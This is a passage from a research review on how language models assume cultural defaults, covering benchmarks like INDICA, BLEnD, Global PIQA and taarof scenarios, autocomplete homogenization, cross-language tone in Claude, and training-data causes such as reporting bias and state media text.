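In a supplementary analysis, the researchers calculated how much of each society's difference from the average society a model reproduced, where 1 would mean all of it. The models averaged 0.18 to 0.29 for Western societies and 0.26 to 0.44 for Asian ones. Although their overall estimates were better for Western countries, the models did not seem to know more about what sets those countries apart.

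Prompting in the language of each society's survey helped a little. In a test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, it raised the average correlation by 0.04 to 0.12 and removed 22 to 69 percent of the shortfall in variation. The shortfall shrank most for Claude Opus 4.6, whose compression went from 0.41 to 0.82, but its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. Most of the added variation evidently did not match the variation in the surveys, as with Model Y.

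The team asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four of their languages to see whether the languages made the differences more accurate or just larger. The extra variation matched the survey better for two models but not for the others. Algeria and Saudi Arabia allowed a cleaner comparison because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the surveyed difference between them, in English or in Arabic. When many countries share a language, the language alone isn't enough to tell which country's norms a user needs.

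### Which society a model assumes

To examine the models' defaults, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling removed the society's name from the prompt and asked for ratings of the same 150 scenarios. They then compared each model's answers with its own estimates for the 90 named societies. The distances below are average differences on the five-point range from −2.5 to 2.5:

| Model | Closest named society | Distance to it | Distance to the average of all 90 |
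|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | United States | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Australia | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 0.11 | 0.23 |

For Claude, the United States came second at 0.17. The default answers also came close to the models' estimates for Britain, New Zealand and Canada, and the three other models' answers came close to those for Australia. Together with the United States, these are the countries whose norms best fitted the advice that models gave in *The Culture Within* when no country was named.

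Being typical doesn't explain why the United States came first. The researchers ranked the 90 societies by how close each model's estimates for them were to its estimates for everywhere else, and the United States came between 40th and 81st.

The result changed when the default answers were compared with what people had actually said. Among the 90 surveyed societies, the United States was only the 4th to 24th closest, depending on the model. The models' default is therefore close to how they depict America, which differs from how Americans answered. The early study of GPT's values similarly found that GPT was closer to Americans than to anyone else but still an outlier.

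The models' strictness may have skewed the second ranking. When a society was named, all four models rated behavior as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average. If they were also too strict when no society was named, their answers would be closer to the surveyed norms of stricter societies, regardless of which behaviors they treated as American. This problem doesn't affect the first comparison, because both sets of answers come from the same model.

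The distances are also small, partly because the models make all societies look alike. Still, the default is recognizably American and could mislead Americans as well as everyone else. A student in Chicago who asks whether something is acceptable may get an answer that reflects a conventional image of the United States that her classmates might not share.

### Five regions of India

A model that knew only national averages would miss differences within a country. Madhusudan and colleagues, whose survey found that people in different parts of India name different gifts for new parents, built a test called INDICA to measure such differences. They asked five people in each of five regions (North, South, East, West and Central) 611 questions about subjects such as food, clothing, money and festivals. A region had a standard answer to a question if at least four of its five respondents gave equivalent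 answers.

At least one region had a standard answer for 515 of the questions, but each of the five regions had one for only 132. All five answers agreed on 52 of those 132 questions, or 39 percent. The regions agreed most often on traffic and transport, where national rules apply, and least often on festivals and rituals. When asked about games at harvest festivals, for example, people in southern India named jallikattu, a contest with bulls, while people in central India named kite flying.

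The 39 percent figure is less precise than it looks. With only five respondents, a region can easily lack a standard answer by chance. If 70 percent of its people followed a custom, at least four of five randomly chosen respondents would name it only about 53 percent of the time. The rule for comparing regions was also strict, counting "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers to a question about fabrics for celebrations. The respondents came from Prolific, an online platform that probably overrepresents Indians who speak English and use the internet a lot.

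Two groups of five people from the same region would presumably disagree on some questions too, and comparing such groups would show how much of the disagreement between regions comes from geography. INDICA is good evidence that much everyday knowledge in India isn't shared nationwide, but weaker evidence of exactly how much.

Madhusudan's team then asked eight models the same questions with the region named, as in "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?" Another model graded the answers. Depending on the model, between 13.4 and 20.9 percent of answers were fully correct. With half credit for partly correct answers, every model scored about 50 percent. GPT-5.2, for example, was fully correct on 18.6 percent of questions and partly correct on 67.6 percent, so its score was $18.6 + 67.6/2 = 52.4$.

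These low rates partly reflect wordiness. Of the 100 partly correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the team examined, 89 contained too much information rather than too little. For example, respondents in West India had said that people avoid black on auspicious holidays, and the model added the new moon, mourning and particular weekdays. Some additions may be true, and a user might not mind them, but they could also obscure the one fact that matters locally or mix in customs from elsewhere. Claude had the lowest share of wrong answers of any model, 10.6 percent, but also one of the lowest shares of fully correct answers, so which model looks best depends largely on the score used.

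Scores varied little between regions. To find which region's answers the models favored by default, the researchers used 79 multiple-choice questions that named no region and offered different regions' standard answers as options. A model with no preference would choose each region's answer about 20 percent of the time. All eight models chose Central India's answers 1.25 to 1.46 times as often as expected and North India's 1.14 to 1.32 times as often. They chose answers from the West and East less often than expected.

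The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that Hindi, the main language of northern and central states, dominates Indian text online and that Bollywood films spread the same customs. Equal shares may not be the right target, because the regions have different populations and a custom from a large region could be a reasonable guess about an unknown Indian user. But that guess would be wrong for many people in Assam or Gujarat, and telling the model that they live in India wouldn't correct it.

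### Practical knowledge in more than 100 languages

Ratings of behavior don't cover other everyday knowledge, such as what to cook, what to pack for school and how to use common objects. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested models on this knowledge with 500 questions, including what preschool children commonly eat as a snack, for 16 countries and regions. About five local people in each place answered each question, and a model's answer counted as correct if it matched any of theirs.

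Sixteen models averaged 79 percent on questions about the United States in English, 51 percent on Iran in Persian, 21 percent on northern Nigeria in Hausa and 12 percent on Ethiopia in Amharic. The models' weak Amharic explains part of the low Ethiopian score, since they did better on questions about Ethiopia in English. For China and Spain, they did better in the local language. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

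But the language of the questions doesn't fully explain the differences in scores. GPT-4 scored 32 points lower on questions about North Korea than on those about South Korea, even though both sets were in Korean. Many of its wrong answers about North Korea described life in the South. It often answered questions about food in West Java with seblak, a famous local dish, whether or not it fit the question. A model that has learned one striking fact about a place can give answers that residents find silly, even if they seem local to outsiders.

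English also worked better than local languages when a model had to produce the knowledge itself. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write statements about daily life in five countries, each describing what people do before or after some action. For all four countries outside England, native speakers judged the English statements correct more often than those in the local language. The gap was sometimes larger when they judged whether statements were specific to the culture. They considered 57 percent of the English statements about Egypt distinctively Egyptian, but only 13 percent of the Arabic ones. For Indonesia, the local language did slightly better on this measure, at 42 percent compared with 40 percent in English. The evidence is modest, with two raters per country and one older model, but it is a reason not to assume that a local language always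 brings out local knowledge.

*Global PIQA* has more recent results and separates language skill from local knowledge more carefully. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries contributed to it. One part has 100 questions in each of 136 language varieties, with two answers per question, written by people who work in the language and checked by native speakers. About 60 percent of these questions involve local foods, customs or other features of a culture. The other part is meant to be as free of local culture as possible. It has 103 questions about physical objects, space, time and counting, translated from English into 131 varieties, with four answers per question.

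Differences between languages caused problems even with the translated questions. The team dropped one about melting and dissolving sugar after finding that at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both. They removed two questions about compass directions from the Ekpeye version because that Nigerian language has no words for north, south, east or west. An Urhobo translator had to borrow words for blue and yellow. A question about something everyone can see, such as sugar disappearing in tea, may still depend on a distinction that not every language makes.

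Some closed models, a group that included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged over 90 percent on both parts. The best open model tested, Gemma 4 31B, averaged 88 percent on the translated questions in European languages and 61 percent in those of Sub-Saharan Africa. High averages also hid some very low scores. These are the best results that any model achieved in five languages:

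| Language | Translated questions (guessing gives 25%) | Local questions (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye | 33% | 65% |
| Idoma | 37% | 75% |
| Urhobo | 66% | 89% |
| Lingala | 92% | 72% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 76% |

In Ekpeye, the best model did little better than guessing on the translated questions. It could hardly use the language, so its score on local questions is a very poor measure of what it knows about Ekpeye life. In Lingala and Plateau Malagasy, the models handled the language well but had trouble with local questions.

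Allowing for guesses makes that contrast sharper. Suppose a model can answer a share $k$ of the questions and picks at random for the rest. With two options, its expected score is $k + (1-k)/2$, so a score of 72 percent in Lingala means that $k$ is 44 percent. With four options, a score of 92 percent means that $k$ is 89 percent. The comparison isn't exact, because different people wrote each language's local questions and some sets are harder than others. A score based on 100 questions also has a margin of error of about 9 points, but the gap is too large to dismiss as noise.

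As with other multiple-choice tests, these scores overstate what models can produce unaided. Some writers of the local questions tried using models to draft them. A group working in Tamil found the drafts consistently inadequate, and a group working in Azerbaijani used none of them. Two of the groups that did start from a model's drafts reported keeping 15 and 22 percent of them after checking.

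## What models assume in open-ended answers and real conversations

Surveys and quizzes give models a set of possible answers and often name a country, but people who ask a chatbot how to reply to an invitation or word an email usually do neither. Some researchers have therefore studied models' open-ended answers, and a few have studied what happens when real people use the models.

### A blank where the country should be

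In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked eight models 1,320 questions about everyday culture, each in 24 languages, without naming a place. The subjects ranged from legends and daily meals to political protests. A typical prompt was "What values shape family life in region/place?", followed by an instruction to be brief and choose the place. GPT-4o mini, one of the eight models, then listed the countries mentioned in the answers.

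The language of the question mattered most. Countries where that language is official accounted for 43 percent of answers from Command R, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, and 78 percent of those from GPT-4o mini. The tendency was stronger in languages with little text online. In Assamese, 83 percent of answers were about a country where it is official, compared with 36 percent in Russian and 31 percent in English. (This is a generous way to count a match. An answer in Spanish about Mexico counts even if the user lives in Bolivia.)

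When the models chose a country where the language isn't official, they chose Japan and the United States far more than any others:

| Model | Mentions of Japan | Mentions of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2,104 | 1,006 |
| Qwen3 Next | 1,861 | 483 |
| Magistral Small | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,493 | 1,493 |
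| Command R | 936 | 2,064 |
| GPT-4o mini | 811 | 944 |

Japan led in five models, the United States led in two, and Gemini was tied. The totals were 13,261 and 9,518.

Japan's lead over the United States is less general than it appears from these totals, which exclude mentions of the United States in English and of Japan in Japanese because those count as matches. In the other 22 languages, Japan was ahead by 10,368 mentions to 8,782, but Japan and the United States each led in 11, and most of the difference came from answers in Chinese and Russian. The most striking result is in English, where Japan came up 2,893 times in about 10,560 answers, nearly as often as all the countries where English is an official language combined.

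The models' frequent choice of Japan doesn't fit well with the hypothesis that they simply default to the West, which would lead them to fill the blank with a Western place such as Ohio. Japan does have four of the five WEIRD characteristics, and it was among the countries whose survey answers most resembled those of the models Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested. But being rich and industrialized doesn't explain why Japan comes up more often than Germany or Canada.

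A better explanation may be that choosing an example is different from making an unstated assumption. An American who had to pick a country whose traditional dances she would describe might well pick Japan because its customs seem distinctive to her. The results by subject fit this explanation, since each country seems to stand out for what it is famous for. The United States led on geography and the economy, Greece stood out on beliefs, and South Korea came third on media and entertainment. A model can pick Japan as an example and still judge behavior by roughly American standards when nobody names a society, as newer models did when they rated everyday norms.

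The language of a question can also change the setting of a model's answer without changing the assumptions behind it. A model may answer a Hindi question by describing family life in India and still give a Hindi speaker advice that rests on assumptions from elsewhere. When models answered survey questions in Hindi, their answers were much closer to Americans' than to Indians'.

### The same blank before and after post-training

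Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions, in English only. They reworded the questions as sentences to complete, to suit the base models. They measured how evenly a model spread its answers with normalized entropy. If $p_i$ is the share of mentions that go to country $i$ and $N$ is the number of countries, this is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i,$$

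which is 1 when every country gets the same share and 0 when one country gets them all.

The score fell after post-training in seven of the eight models from Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 0.79 to 0.65. The exception, Gemma 2 9B, rose from 0.70 to 0.71. The post-trained models concentrated on the United States and Japan, even though most of them named more countries in total.

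The developers of the OLMo family of models also release intermediate versions, which show when in training the change happens. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2's score dropped from 0.84 to 0.63 during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers, and was 0.64 at the end of training. The 32-billion-parameter version's score fell from 0.77 to 0.65, then rose to 0.71.

Some of this drop may come from the formula. If $N$ is the number of countries a model named, which is the usual choice, naming more countries lowers the score even if entropy stays the same. Gemma 2 27B named 80 countries before post-training and 154 after, and its score fell from 0.77 to 0.73. On that assumption, its entropy before dividing by $\log N$ rose from about 3.4 to 3.7. The same calculation still gives a clear fall for both Llama models and for Mistral's, so the narrowing seems real in some families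 and doubtful in others. The result also covers only which country a model picks as an example, and post-training may not change other assumptions in the same way.

### Knowing the country and not using it

Forcing a model to name a place makes its choice visible. In most conversations the choice stays hidden, and the test of measurement units by Miao and colleagues is useful because it splits the hidden process into two steps. For a conversation $X$, a possible answer $y$ and possible countries $B$, the model should in principle combine them like this:

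$$P(y \mid X) = \sum_{B} P(y \mid X, B)\, P(B \mid X)$$

For each country, the model should consider how well an answer would suit someone from there and how likely the user is to come from there, given what they have written. Suppose a user gives a phone number in the French format, and the model estimates an 80 percent chance that they are from France, 10 percent Israel and 10 percent the United States. People in France and Israel use Celsius, so the model should answer in Celsius 90 percent of the time.

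Choosing the right unit should be easier than naming the country. Nine of the ten countries in the study use Celsius, so a model that guesses the wrong country would usually still choose the right temperature scale. It needs the exact country only for prices, because each country has its own currency.

Yet the models named the country far more often than they used its units. Miao and colleagues wrote conversations about photographs, such as one of a thermometer marked in both Fahrenheit and Celsius, and varied how much each conversation revealed about where the user was from. In one version, the user mentions nothing local. In others, a customer-service agent asks for a name and then a phone number, and the user gives "Antoine" or "Zhang Wei" and a number in the local format. In the last, the user says where they are from. The 3,672 conversations covered temperature, distance, speed, room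 size and price. Without hints, the models chose suitable units 30 to 60 percent of the time. As hints were added, this rate rose much more slowly than the rate at which the models named the country.

The prompt included an instruction to suit the answer to the user's cultural background. Few users would add that instruction, so the gap could be larger in ordinary use. The gap narrowed for most models when the user stated their country, but Llama 3.2 11B still often gave the wrong units.

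People who had lived in each country also took the test, playing the chatbot. They chose suitable units 91 percent of the time, but only 75 percent of the time when the conversation contained American hints instead, so people also choose the wrong units fairly often.

The models' written reasoning suggests why it helped to tell them to work out the user's background first. With that instruction, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL explicitly derived the unit from the country in 97 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for the smallest Gemma 4 model. The larger model could already identify the user's country and the unit used there, but it needed the instruction to connect the two.

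Writing in the local language did not entirely solve the problem. In a small check, the researchers translated the conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese. Qwen then identified the country almost every time, but with no other hints it still gave 29 percent of prices in dollars.

Miao and colleagues also tested expressions with no official definition, such as "afternoon" and "evening," either of which could describe 6 p.m. When they showed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite pictures of clocks, a single hint about the user's country changed its answer for one clock from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries. The model was reacting to the presence of a hint, largely regardless of the country. A test that checked only whether answers change when a user sounds foreign would have counted this as cultural sensitivity.

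### The taxi driver who refuses payment

The right units can be looked up in a table, but courtesy often depends on assumptions that reverse the literal meaning of what people say. At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest this time." The offer is a gesture of respect, and both know that the driver expects his fare, so the passenger should insist on paying.

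This is an example of *taarof*, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people refuse what they want, offer what they don't expect to give and play down compliments. A passenger who doesn't share the tacit assumption that such offers aren't meant literally will thank the driver and leave without paying.

*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) presents 450 role-play scenarios based on such exchanges. In about 70 percent of them, Persian custom calls for taarof. For instance, if your boss gets up for coffee and asks whether you want some, you should decline at first. In the rest, taarof would be out of place. For example, an employee who has brought a traditional drink for everyone may feel slighted if the chief executive turns it down.

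Five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, gave a suitable reply in only 34 to 42 percent of the scenarios that called for taarof, compared with 76 to 93 percent of the others. We would expect this pattern from someone who takes every offer at face value, since doing so works well when the offer is sincere.

The researchers gave 30 of the scenarios to three groups of 11 people. Native Persian speakers responded appropriately in 82 percent of the scenarios that called for taarof, people who grew up with Persian as a heritage language in 60 percent, and non-Iranians in 42 percent. One non-Iranian, told by a host "I won't take no for an answer", replied "Excuse me? I said no!" The models did about as well as the non-Iranians. Gohari Sadr and colleagues see this as a bias toward Western directness, which is plausible, but anyone from a society that takes such offers literally would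 make the same mistakes. The models did best on scenarios about gifts, which people in China, Japan and Arab countries also customarily refuse at first.

Being polite in general did not ensure that a reply followed taarof. A politeness classifier rated 84 percent of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 42 percent of its replies followed taarof where it was expected. For example, saying "That's very kind, thank you so much" to a driver who declines payment is polite, but it leaves the driver unpaid. Developers who check that their model is courteous in every language could miss this kind of failure.

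The models had evidently learned more about taarof than their answers showed. Removing the statement that each scenario took place in Iran made almost no difference to the three larger models, but translating the scenarios into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's success rate from 37 to 69 percent and GPT-4o's by 33 percentage points. Including twelve worked examples in the prompt also raised Llama 3's rate from 37 to 58 percent, and further training on taarof raised it to 79 percent.

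Switching to Persian helps much more than survey studies would suggest, since in those studies a change of language moves models' answers in mostly unhelpful directions. Taarof may be a special case because it consists of set phrases. In Persian text, the driver's words presumably often appear next to a passenger's protest, whereas in English "be my guest" usually comes before someone accepts. Switching languages might help less with a custom that has no set wording, such as how late to arrive at a dinner.

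Some replies were also correct for the wrong reason. GPT-4o followed taarof in 44 percent of scenarios when the user was a woman and 31 percent when the user was a man, though the expected behavior was the same. One reply refused to let a female friend pay for dinner because "it's customary in our culture for the man to cover the meal". Insisting on paying was right, but the model justified it with a stereotype. In another case, GPT-4o declined a colleague's offer to share her lunch, saying that sharing food between men and women was inappropriate in Iran.

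A score of 100 percent is not the right goal, for two reasons. The expected replies came from academic and cultural guides, and Iranians themselves gave different ones almost a fifth of the time. Each scenario also ended after one reply, but real taarof goes back and forth, and part of the skill is knowing when to stop refusing.

### Autocomplete for Indian and American writers

A user who gets a poor answer about a taxi fare can explain the situation and ask again. But many people now also use language models through autocomplete in an email program, where they can't tell the model anything about themselves except through what they type in the email.

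Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested how AI suggestions affect people's writing. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in one country all their lives. Everyone wrote short pieces in English about a favorite food, celebrity and festival, plus an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned people to write either alone or with GPT-4o, which suggested up to ten words whenever the writer paused.

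GPT-4o had only the topic and what the person had typed so far. Its first suggestion for a favorite food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. No Indian participant ended up writing about the first celebrity it suggested. The model did make Indian suggestions once the text gave it an Indian context, but the writer had to provide that context without its help.

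Suggestions made essays by Indians and Americans more alike. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which compares numerical summaries of two texts and is higher when their content and style are similar. The average similarity between an Indian's and an American's essay on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. A simple program that guessed the writer's nationality from these summaries was right 91 percent of the time for essays written without suggestions and 84 percent for those written with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 83 to 60 percent, hardly better than the roughly 55 percent it would have achieved by always guessing "Indian".

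The email result is the most interesting for tacit assumptions because an email to a boss rarely mentions festivals or food. The two groups' emails must therefore have differed mostly in how they asked. Most of that difference disappeared when they wrote with GPT-4o's help.

It is harder to show that Indians moved toward Americans rather than everyone moving toward GPT-4o. Essays also became more alike within each country, as expected when the model supplies about half the words. To find the direction of the shift, Agarwal and colleagues compared essays written with suggestions to essays written without them by people from the other country. Suggestions brought Indians' essays 0.22 standard deviations closer to those of unaided Americans, and Americans' essays 0.12 closer to those of unaided Indians. Both effects are small. Indians also took more of their text from the model (53 percent,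 versus 42 percent for Americans), so their writing would probably have moved further even if GPT-4o's style had been equally foreign to both groups.

The essays themselves give better evidence about the direction. One participant writing without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with family at Diwali, lighting earthen lamps and honoring cows. Another, writing with suggestions, called Diwali a favorite because of the lights and sweets, and a time of happiness and warmth. One unaided writer described cooking biryani in the Malabar style with nutmeg and eating it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. An assisted writer praised its "rich flavors and spices". Nothing in the assisted passages is false, but they could introduce the festival or the dish to someone who had never heard of it. These are a few chosen examples, though, from different writers.

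There was less evidence that the suggestions changed what people liked. Most people ignored the suggestion of pizza and wrote about what they had in mind. Three of the 36 Indians with suggestions chose sushi, compared with none of the 24 without. Christmas was the favorite festival of 13.9 percent of Indians with suggestions and 12.5 percent of those without.

The paper also reports that Americans benefited more from the suggestions, but this is true only of the speed they gained per accepted suggestion. Overall, Indians finished 35 percent faster with suggestions and Americans 30 percent faster, a difference that wasn't statistically reliable. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the Americans' larger gain per suggestion partly to Indians having to edit the suggestions more, but the evidence for this is weak. Indians edited at least one suggestion in 63.5 percent of tasks and Americans in 59.4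 percent, a gap too small to distinguish from chance with so few participants.

### Warmer in Hindi, stricter in Russian

Experiments like this show what people do with a task that researchers set. Studying how models handle the tasks people bring requires access to real conversations, which usually only the companies that run the models have.

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, is the largest study of this kind to compare languages. It covers 309,815 conversations in the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, all involving requests with no single right answer, such as whether to take a new job. A third of the conversations were with each of three models, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The conversations took place over two weeks in May, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

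Another copy of Claude marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, each response expressed. The researchers then reduced the list to four scales, based on which values tended to appear together. One runs from warmth, where responses are positive and encouraging, to rigor, where they correct details and ask for evidence. The other three contrast deference with caution, depth with brevity, and candor about uncertainty with getting the job done. Before comparing languages, the researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed.

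Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it joked and affirmed people's ideas and work more often. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, most deferential in Arabic, most cautious in English, and most willing to admit its own errors in Dutch. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

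Claude's tone varies by language and English falls next to Russian, a pattern that a Western default would not produce. But the study doesn't show that Claude has learned each language's conversational norms, because it has no human comparison, such as how frankly Hindi and Russian speakers judge each other's business plans. Claude may be following local expectations of courtesy or a stereotype of them. Anthropic also suggests that its training may produce the intended behavior more reliably in languages with more data, and says it doesn't yet know how much of the variation is desirable.

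The four scales together capture only 15 percent of the variation between conversations that remained after the adjustments, so they miss most of what makes one response differ from another. The labels may also be biased. If Claude reads the same sentence as warmer in Hindi than in Russian, the study would report a difference in tone that isn't there. Anthropic tested for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages but could not rule out some remaining bias, according to The Decoder.

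### Watching use and setting tests

The Claude study picked up a difference in tone that no test in this field had looked for. Researchers who write cultural tests ask about gifts, festivals and moral dilemmas, and they score whether the content of an answer is right. Few would check whether a model is more encouraging about a spreadsheet in Arabic than in Dutch, though a user might meet that difference every day. Real conversations also contain the hints people actually give and show how often a cultural assumption matters.

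But conversations don't come with correct answers, so nobody can tell from the conversations alone whether Claude's warmth in Hindi is a mistake. Miao and colleagues, by contrast, could say that a model was wrong to give a French user Fahrenheit, and Gohari Sadr and colleagues could ask Iranians what a passenger should say. Requests also vary from person to person. People who write to Claude in Hindi may differ from Indians who write to it in English in age, schooling or what they want, and adjusting for topic and task removes only the differences that were labeled. The writing experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning who got suggestions, but it asked for essays that few people would write unprompted.

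Access is also a problem, because a company that studies its own model chooses what to measure and publish. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. If such arrangements last, researchers could turn people's real requests into controlled tests. For example, they could give Claude the same business plan in Hindi and Russian, then ask entrepreneurs in Delhi and Moscow how favorable Claude's feedback sounds and whether a colleague would have put it that way.

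## Where in training the assumptions enter

When GPT-4o helped people write about a favorite festival, its first suggestion was always Christmas, even for writers in India. The model may have learned from more text about Christmas than about Diwali. Indians may seldom explain Diwali to each other, or the people who rated the model's answers in post-training may have preferred the ones about Christmas. Any of these causes could produce the suggestion, and each would need a different remedy.

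To tell such causes apart, researchers have to change one part of training and see whether the model's answers change. This is expensive, so they have mostly done it with small models and with the later stages of training. Much of the other evidence comes from comparing finished models that differ in many ways.

### Who writes the text

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining, is a little over 40 percent English. Hindi has about 600 million speakers but makes up around 0.2 percent of the archive. Many people write nothing online. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated in late 2025 that 2.2 billion people did not use the internet. Developers filter the archive and add other sources. The leading companies don't publish the resulting mixture, so outsiders can't tell how much of a current model's training text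 comes from any one society.

If the mix of training text sets a model's default assumptions, models trained on more languages should be less WEIRD. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) asked five older models questions from the World Values Survey. GPT-3.5's answers were the most similar to those of WEIRD countries, and the answers of BLOOM, a model designed for many languages, were the least similar. This is only a correlation, and the models also differ in size, age and post-training. BLOOM was also fairly weak, so its answers may have been partly random, which would make them look less WEIRD whatever text it was trained on.

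A model built for one language should be a better test, but Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, could not place AceGPT, a model intended for Arabic speakers, on the Inglehart-Welzel map of values because it declined to answer the question about national pride. They could place ten of the 12 models they tried, including four from China, and all ten fell on the self-expression side of the map. Changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, about as far as some countries are from each other. That much variation could easily hide a modest effect of Arabic training text.

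Text in a society's language is also a poor substitute for text from that society. Nguyen and Ahmad cite a 2024 study by Naous and others in which even models trained only on Arabic defaulted to Western cultural settings. Arabic text includes translated news and reviews of American films, just as English text includes a lot of writing by Indians and Nigerians. Adding more text in a language may therefore teach a model less local common sense than one would expect from the language's share of the data.

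### What the writers leave out

Even a perfectly balanced collection of text would misrepresent everyday life, because people write about what seems worth mentioning. In their 2013 paper *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme challenged the assumption that how often something appears in text reflects how often it occurs in the world. Reporting bias is the gap between these two frequencies. For example, "people murder" is a more likely phrase than "people breathe", and "green banana" is more likely than "yellow banana".

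Suppose that in some town 95 percent of dinner guests take off their shoes at the door. People who write about these dinners mention the shoes once in 1,000 times when a guest takes them off, but once in 10 times when a guest keeps them on, because that makes a story. Out of 10,000 guests, 9,500 take off their shoes, which produces about 10 mentions, and 500 keep them on, which produces 50. In general, if $p$ is how often something happens and $m$ is how often writers mention it when it does, then

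$$\frac{\text{mentions of } a}{\text{mentions of } b} = \frac{p_a}{p_b} \times \frac{m_a}{m_b}.$$

Here the ratio of usual to rare behavior in the text is $19 \times 0.01 = 0.19$, so the rare behavior looks about five times as common as the usual one. Collecting more text of the same kind does not change the ratio.

A language model does more than count mentions. If the story adds that the host was horrified, that detail is a clue to the norm. But the model has to learn the norm from the exceptions, so it will learn little about norms that people rarely break or don't bother to complain about. This is consistent with models' estimates being better for vulgar behavior.

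Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models that learn from captioned pictures. Someone who posts a photograph writes "at the game today!" rather than "a photo of 37 people standing behind a field". They estimated that only 0.1 percent of captions in LAION, a very large collection of web images, describe where things are in relation to each other, while 3.2 percent contain the word "black". Models trained on such captions were bad at counting and judging positions. Making the models and the collection larger didn't solve this, and neither did adding captions translated from other languages.

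Changing the instructions for caption writers worked better. For the same photographs, more detailed instructions produced two to three times as many captions with counts and positions as standard instructions did, and further training on such captions improved the models. Because this experiment changed the data, it supports a causal claim, though only about pictures.

Customs differ from counting because a visitor may well mention a custom that locals leave out, whereas everyone leaves out that a dropped ball will fall. Adding text from other societies could therefore help a model learn customs more than it helped with captions, though the model would learn them from a visitor's point of view.

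### What the text says about a place

Writers also disagree about the things they do mention, as the English- and Chinese-language newspapers did when they explained two murders. If all the text in one language comes from the same side, a model could answer differently in different languages even though no one at the company intended it.

The best evidence that assumptions enter through training text concerns politics. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues report six studies of text that the Chinese government scripts or coordinates. They searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text, and found that 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, matched such material, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent. Commercial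 models could also complete distinctive phrases from state media, which suggests that the models had learned from that material.

The researchers then tested for a causal effect by further pretraining Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on this material. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80 percent of comparisons, where chance would give 50 percent. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the model answered yes before the additional training and answered that China is a democracy afterward.

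Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* advises some caution about this experiment, because recently added documents influence a model more than those it learned from earlier. A commercial model is trained on the same text mixed in with the rest of its data. The experiment shows that such text can shift answers, but the size of the shift may be quite different in ChatGPT.

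The evidence on commercial models is correlational. Nine people compared pairs of answers without knowing the original language, and 75.3 percent of the time they judged the answer originally in Chinese more favorable to China. Across 37 countries that each have a dominant language, answers in the local language favored the government more where the press was less free. The pattern persisted when the team repeated the audit with newer models, including GPT-5.5. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, and some of their citizens may sincerely praise their leaders in writing. Still, the experiment on Llama 2 makes the training text a plausible cause.

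Governments can also influence a model directly. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes regulations that require companies there to restrict politically sensitive content. These rules could explain why a Chinese model avoids a subject, but they are unlikely to explain why ChatGPT is more favorable to China when it answers in Chinese. When models come from different countries, the effects of training data and government rules are difficult to separate. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found that a model's answers vary with both its language and its region of origin, and points out that the region affects both the choice of training data and the moderation rules.

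Governments don't coordinate what people write about birthday presents or late colleagues, so the effect on everyday assumptions is probably weaker and less uniform. But the mechanism would be the same, since a model trained on thousands of repetitions of one explanation in a language is likely to repeat it in that language.

### Who rates the answers

After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, developers usually use preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of answers where raters have marked one as better. Often a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices and scores new answers in their place.

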